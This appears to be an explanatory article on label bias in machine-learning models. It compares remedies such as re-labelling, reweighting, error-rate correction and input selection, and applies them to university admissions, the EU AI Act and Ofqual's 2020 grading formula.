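The first two rows describe the same model. Its gap between younger and older patients looked 40% larger than it was when measured against the automated outlines. In the two-group example, biased labels hid a gap completely. A developer who finds a gap using suspect labels therefore can't tell whether the real one is larger or smaller.

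Training on the automated outlines increased the real gap by 66%, but this figure is less certain. In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues gave the model automated outlines for older patients only where these closely matched the experts'. The gap still rose by 43%, to 0.057, although they describe it as stable. If such a minor change to the labels can move the gap that far, some of the 66% may be due to chance.

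### Collecting better labels

The most direct remedy is to pay for better labels on a sample of cases and compare them with the old ones. An exam board could ask senior examiners to re-mark old scripts without knowing whose they were. Suppose that, within each group, the differences between old and new marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. With $n$ scripts per group, the estimated bias has a standard error of

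$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For 100 scripts per group, this is 1.4 points, small enough to detect a 5-point bias. Detecting a 1-point bias would take about 800 scripts per group. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data about disadvantaged groups to test models rather than train them, and a sample of this size would be enough for many tests.

New labels help only if they do not share the faults of the old ones. Re-marking an exam can reveal a harsh examiner but not an unfair question, because the second examiner marks answers to the same question.

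More labels from the old source can make matters worse. Besides their census experiment, Li and colleagues studied 1,471 tweets. About ten people had rated each tweet as offensive or not. As a deliberate worst case, Li and colleagues gave the model the label from each tweet's most biased rater. They also had better labels, from people told to consider a tweet's context.

As the model trained on more of the biased labels, the gap between its accuracy on tweets in African American English and on other tweets seemed to shrink, but the gap was growing when measured against the better labels. Extra labels help a model learn whatever pattern they contain, including the raters' prejudice.

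Some data-collection methods automatically seek more examples from the group on which the model is least accurate. In this experiment, the biased labels indicated the wrong group, because they made the model appear less accurate on the other tweets when it was actually less accurate on those in African American English.

### Checking one proxy against another

If better labels are unavailable, a second imperfect one may still be useful. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use diagrams of cause and effect to work out when. An exam grade is partly an effect of what a pupil knows. They count such a proxy as unbiased if people with the same value of the construct have the same chance of each label, whatever their group:

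$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y^*, G) = P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y^*).$$

Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health care shows how to use a second proxy. At the same risk score, Black and white patients had similar costs but different numbers of chronic illnesses. If the illness count is unbiased, meaning that groups with the same need for care would have the same count, then the two groups' needs must also differ at that score.

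Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the second proxy might be too crude to reveal one. Researchers also have to know that the second proxy is unbiased, which they can learn only by studying how people produced the records. For example, a teacher's assessment is a poor check on a chemistry exam if both penalise pupils for weak English.

### Reweighting the records

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2020) correct a model without collecting new labels. They acknowledge that this requires assumptions about how the biased labels relate to the true ones. They assume that the true labels meet some standard of fairness, such as an equal share of positive labels in every group, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows.

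Under these assumptions, a developer can leave every label as it is and change how much each record counts in training. In the simplest version, records from the disadvantaged group get the weights

$$w_{\text{positive}} = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}.$$

The algorithm starts with $\lambda = 0$, so that all records count equally, and trains a model. It then compares the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too low, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, recalculates the weights and trains the model again. Jiang and Nachum repeated this 100 times.

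Suppose a university admitted 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the model's only input is the applicant's sex. The algorithm converges to $e^{\lambda} = 7/3$, which gives women's admissions a weight of 0.7 and their rejections a weight of 0.3. The 30 admissions then have a total weight of 21, as do the 70 rejections, so the model predicts a 50% chance of admission for women, the same as for men.

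The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled a random 20% of the training pictures as the digit 2, whatever digit they showed. A model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of the test digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 97.0%, close to the 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels.

However, the researchers had given the algorithm the correct share of 2s, 10% of the digits, and nobody knows what share of a university's female applicants deserved a place. If only 30 of the 100 women did, the old decisions were fair and reweighting would introduce a bias. The method cannot be used to test whether two groups are equal, because it starts from Friedler and colleagues' assumption that "we're all equal".

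On the COMPAS data, Jiang and Nachum reduced their measure of unequal predictions from 0.205 to 0.016, but the model's error rate, measured against recorded rearrests, rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. Without a record of who really reoffended, we cannot know whether the additional errors were wrong predictions or correct ones that the rearrest records count as wrong.

### Estimating each group's error rate

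A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong in each group can correct for it without assuming that the groups are equal. Let $a$ be the share of deserving applicants in a group whom officers rejected, and $b$ the share of undeserving ones whom they admitted. If an applicant has a probability $p$ of deserving a place, the probability of a recorded admission is

$$\tilde{p} = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{\tilde{p} - b}{1 - a - b}.$$

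In the earlier example, officers rejected 20% of the women who deserved a place and made no other mistakes. A woman with a 72% chance of a recorded admission therefore has a $0.72/0.8 = 90\%$ chance of deserving a place.

This explains why a model that is fair according to biased labels can be unfair in reality. Suppose a man and a woman both have a 72% chance of a recorded admission. A model that gives them the same score is fair according to the records, but he has a 72% chance of deserving a place and she has a 90% chance. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) derive a general version of this result in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*.

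One method uses estimated error rates to penalise a model during training if the same score means different things for different groups. In tests on eight datasets, it reduced these differences by up to 7.2% without a significant loss of accuracy.

The correction requires accurate estimates of the error rates. Developers can estimate them from a small sample with reliable labels, or from cases where the true label is obvious. If officers rejected only 10% of deserving women but the developer assumes 20%, a woman with a 50% chance of deserving a place will get a corrected prediction of 56%. The formula also requires errors to depend only on the group and the true label. It would fail if officers were prejudiced only against borderline female applicants.

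When the error rate is unknown, a developer can calculate the results for a range of plausible values, an approach known as sensitivity analysis. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this approach and credits Fogliato and colleagues with an early version for biased labels. If the assessors in the two-group example took between 0 and 5 points off group B, the model underrates that group by between 0 and 5 points. The developer can then work out how much bias would change a decision, although the actual amount remains unknown.

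### Removing suspect labels

Another approach is to find individual labels that look wrong and delete them before training. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) does this separately for each group, because prejudice may cause different mistakes in different groups.

Take 100 women with strong applications, who all deserve a place, and 100 with weak ones, who do not. Officers reject 30 of the strong applicants at random and all the weak ones. The method has three steps:

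1. Train a model on the women's records alone and use it to predict each woman's chance of admission, leaving her own record out of the training data for that prediction. It predicts about 70% for strong applicants and 0% for weak ones.
2. Calculate the average prediction for women with a recorded admission, which is 70%, and for those with a recorded rejection, which is about 16%.
3. Delete any rejection with a prediction of at least 70%, and any admission with a prediction of 16% or less.

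The last step deletes only the 30 mistaken rejections. A model trained on the remaining records predicts that every strong applicant will get in.

The test of the method used social media posts about young adults and older people. Each post had one label from a single question about whether it was hate speech, and a more reliable label from eight questions, such as whether it incited violence. The method found more of the wrong single-question labels than a standard version that trained one model for both groups, and about the same share of the labels it deleted were wrong.

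The method would miss a consistent prejudice. If officers rejected every applicant from a women's college, the model would learn to predict those rejections, and they would look correct. If assessors took 5 points off everyone in a group, no label would stand out either. Li and colleagues accept that errors linked to characteristics other than the group and the true label need different methods.

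### Why fewer inputs can help

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when the labels are biased, even if the added information is accurate. Developers often include all the information they have, assuming that whatever is useless won't affect the predictions.

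Their main example is a model that predicts new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. Suppose police make an arrest for 60% of offences in one neighbourhood and 30% in another, and two people, one from each, have three past arrests. The first has probably committed about five offences and the second about ten. Suppose also that people drift back towards the average over time, and that the average is six offences in both places. If each person's next total is halfway between their own past and the average, the outcomes are:

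| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past offences | 5 | 10 |
| Expected future offences | 5.5 | 8 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.3 | 2.4 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person than for the second, even though the first will probably commit fewer crimes. A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives the two people the same score, so it predicts arrests less accurately but crime more accurately.

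Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a developer should usually leave out an input if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it goes with a higher label but a lower value of the construct, or the reverse. The proof requires the model's prediction to change linearly with that input. If the labels contain only random errors, more information generally helps.

A developer can check how neighbourhood relates to arrests but has to assume how it relates to crime. One study used real rearrest records for 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate the crimes. If people in heavily policed areas do commit many more crimes, leaving neighbourhood out of the model makes its predictions worse.

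Under the same rule, whether to use school history depends on what a grade is for. Among pupils with the same GCSEs, those at schools with strong records tend to get better A-level grades. If good teaching is the cause, they also know more, so school history is useful for estimating knowledge. But a pupil who got the same GCSEs after worse teaching may have more potential. If so, a strong school record is associated with higher grades but lower potential, and a university looking for potential would do better without it.

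### Comparing remedies on admissions data

Isley and colleagues compared several ways of limiting a model's inputs, using the master's applications to which they had added an artificial advantage for men. Their original inputs, embeddings of the full application documents, revealed gender almost perfectly.

Redacting the documents, the obvious remedy, does not remove all the information they contain about gender. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral text, a model could still predict an applicant's gender with an AUC of 81.3%, probably because men and women tend to have different experiences or describe them differently. A model trained on redacted documents can therefore still learn to favour applications that resemble those of men. It will always pass a test that swaps names and pronouns, because redaction makes the two versions identical.

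Another approach was to remove everything in the embeddings correlated with gender. If this works perfectly, a model admits men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants, even when one group is better qualified. The resulting model admitted a weaker class than the best alternative did and still showed moderate bias.

Another method averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, so both versions receive the same prediction. But this removed the small advantage that the original model gave women when trained on correct scores. That advantage probably made up for relevant information missing from the embeddings, so removing it penalised qualified women.

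In the most successful method, the researchers worked with admissions officers to list 396 criteria that ought to matter, instead of removing signs of gender. Most of the criteria concerned academic records, such as grades in calculus, and others covered work experience, essays and recommendation letters. A language model rated each application on these criteria, and a second model learned to predict the admissions score from the ratings.

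The criteria were weak predictors of gender, with an AUC of 61.7%. At every level of artificial bias, the model built on them had almost no measurable bias between male and female versions, and the class it selected was the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. The embeddings predicted the biased scores better, so a developer who relied on an ordinary accuracy test would have chosen the worse model.

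This comparison somewhat favoured the criteria, because the researchers treated the officers' original scores as correct and had built the criteria from the officers' scoring guide. They had also revised the criteria when the results differed from the officers' judgement. A separate test used students' first-year grades in quantitative courses instead of admissions scores, and the criteria again selected better students than the embeddings did. But that test covered only applicants who were admitted and chose to enrol.

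The researchers also acknowledge that good criteria take time and expertise to develop, and that they studied only one programme. More importantly, biased labels can still distort how much weight a legitimate criterion gets, as in the test that favoured certain degree subjects. At high levels of that bias, selecting on the criteria produced a weaker class than selecting on the embeddings. Leaving out group membership can also be a mistake in medicine, where membership sometimes helps to predict a patient's risk.

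### Data bias profiles and the EU AI Act

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" with each dataset. It contains three measures that need no correct labels:

| Measure | What the developer calculates |
|---|---|
| Representation | The difference between the two groups' shares of the records |
| Label bias | How much better a model separates positive from negative cases for the advantaged group |
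| Proxies for the group | How well the other inputs predict group membership |

To test the profile, the researchers added each fault to seven datasets. In nearly every case, only the matching measure rose. The exception was COMPAS, where the measure of label bias barely rose. The profiles also helped predict which remedies would work. Removing the input most closely linked to the group made predictions much fairer for a census dataset with strong proxies, but made little difference for one with weak proxies.

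They had created label bias by changing randomly chosen positive labels to negative, which makes a group's outcomes harder to predict. A more systematic bias could go undetected. Suppose assessors pass men with at least 60 marks but women only with at least 65, and the model knows each person's sex and mark. It can separate passes from fails perfectly in both groups, so the measure is zero, even though every woman with a mark from 60 to 64 has the wrong label.

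A high value can also be a false alarm if one group's outcomes are naturally harder to predict. The researchers accept that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data about groups that really differ. They have set no threshold for an acceptable profile, so for now the profile is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

The profile is partly meant to help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as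 late as 2 December 2027.

Ceccon and colleagues complain that the Act does not explain how to check for bias in practice. In their experiments, biased labels did more damage than poor representation, so they think lawmakers and researchers put too much emphasis on representation.

A less prominent requirement in the Act, that developers state what they assume their data measure, may be more useful against label bias. The designers of the American health-care algorithm would have had to write down their assumption that cost measured the need for care, which might have led someone to question it.

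The Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, and Ofqual's formula may be too simple to count as AI. Even if the Act had applied, its rules on data might not have prevented the 2020 failure. The past grades covered nearly every pupil in earlier years and probably contained few clerical errors, but they belonged to different pupils from those being graded in 2020.

### What could Ofqual have done in 2020?

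Re-marking a sample of old scripts could have revealed biased marking in earlier years, but it would not have helped an outstanding chemistry student at a school whose poor past results had been marked accurately.

Reweighting could have helped a strong pupil at a school with weak results. Exam boards could have weighted the past results so that pupils with similar GCSEs had the same chance of an A at every school. But this would assume that all schools teach equally well, and its effect would be much like Ireland's decision to leave out schools' past results. Deleting suspect labels could have made things worse, because a single past A* at a school with weak results looks like a mistake, and deleting it would remove the only evidence that a pupil there can get one.

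Estimating error rates was a more promising way to correct teachers' grades. The best evidence of a school's generosity came from comparing its past predictions for university applicants with the applicants' results. Exam boards could have used this evidence to adjust the centre assessment grades, so that each pupil's grade started from a judgement about that pupil. But teachers make university predictions for a different purpose, and a school that was cautious in 2019 might have been generous in 2020.

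Ofqual could also have run a sensitivity analysis before results day, using the data it already had. For example, if every school's past share of pupils at each grade or better might be 2 percentage points too low, about 2% of pupils could lose a grade at each of the six grade boundaries. Across all six, that is roughly 86,000 of the 718,276 A-level grades. That is far too many to check by hand, but the estimate would have shown ministers and the public roughly how uncertain the grades were.

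The boards could then have concentrated on the pupils whose grades the model was most likely to have got wrong, such as those who ranked first at a weak school and had excellent GCSEs. Cambridge Assessment's highest estimate was 4,000 such pupils, fewer than two for each of the 2,547 schools and colleges in Ofqual's later analysis. Schools had submitted their rankings in early June, so the boards had about two months to ask for these pupils' coursework and mock exams. Examiners would at least have been judging the pupils' own work, although the pupils had done it under different conditions.
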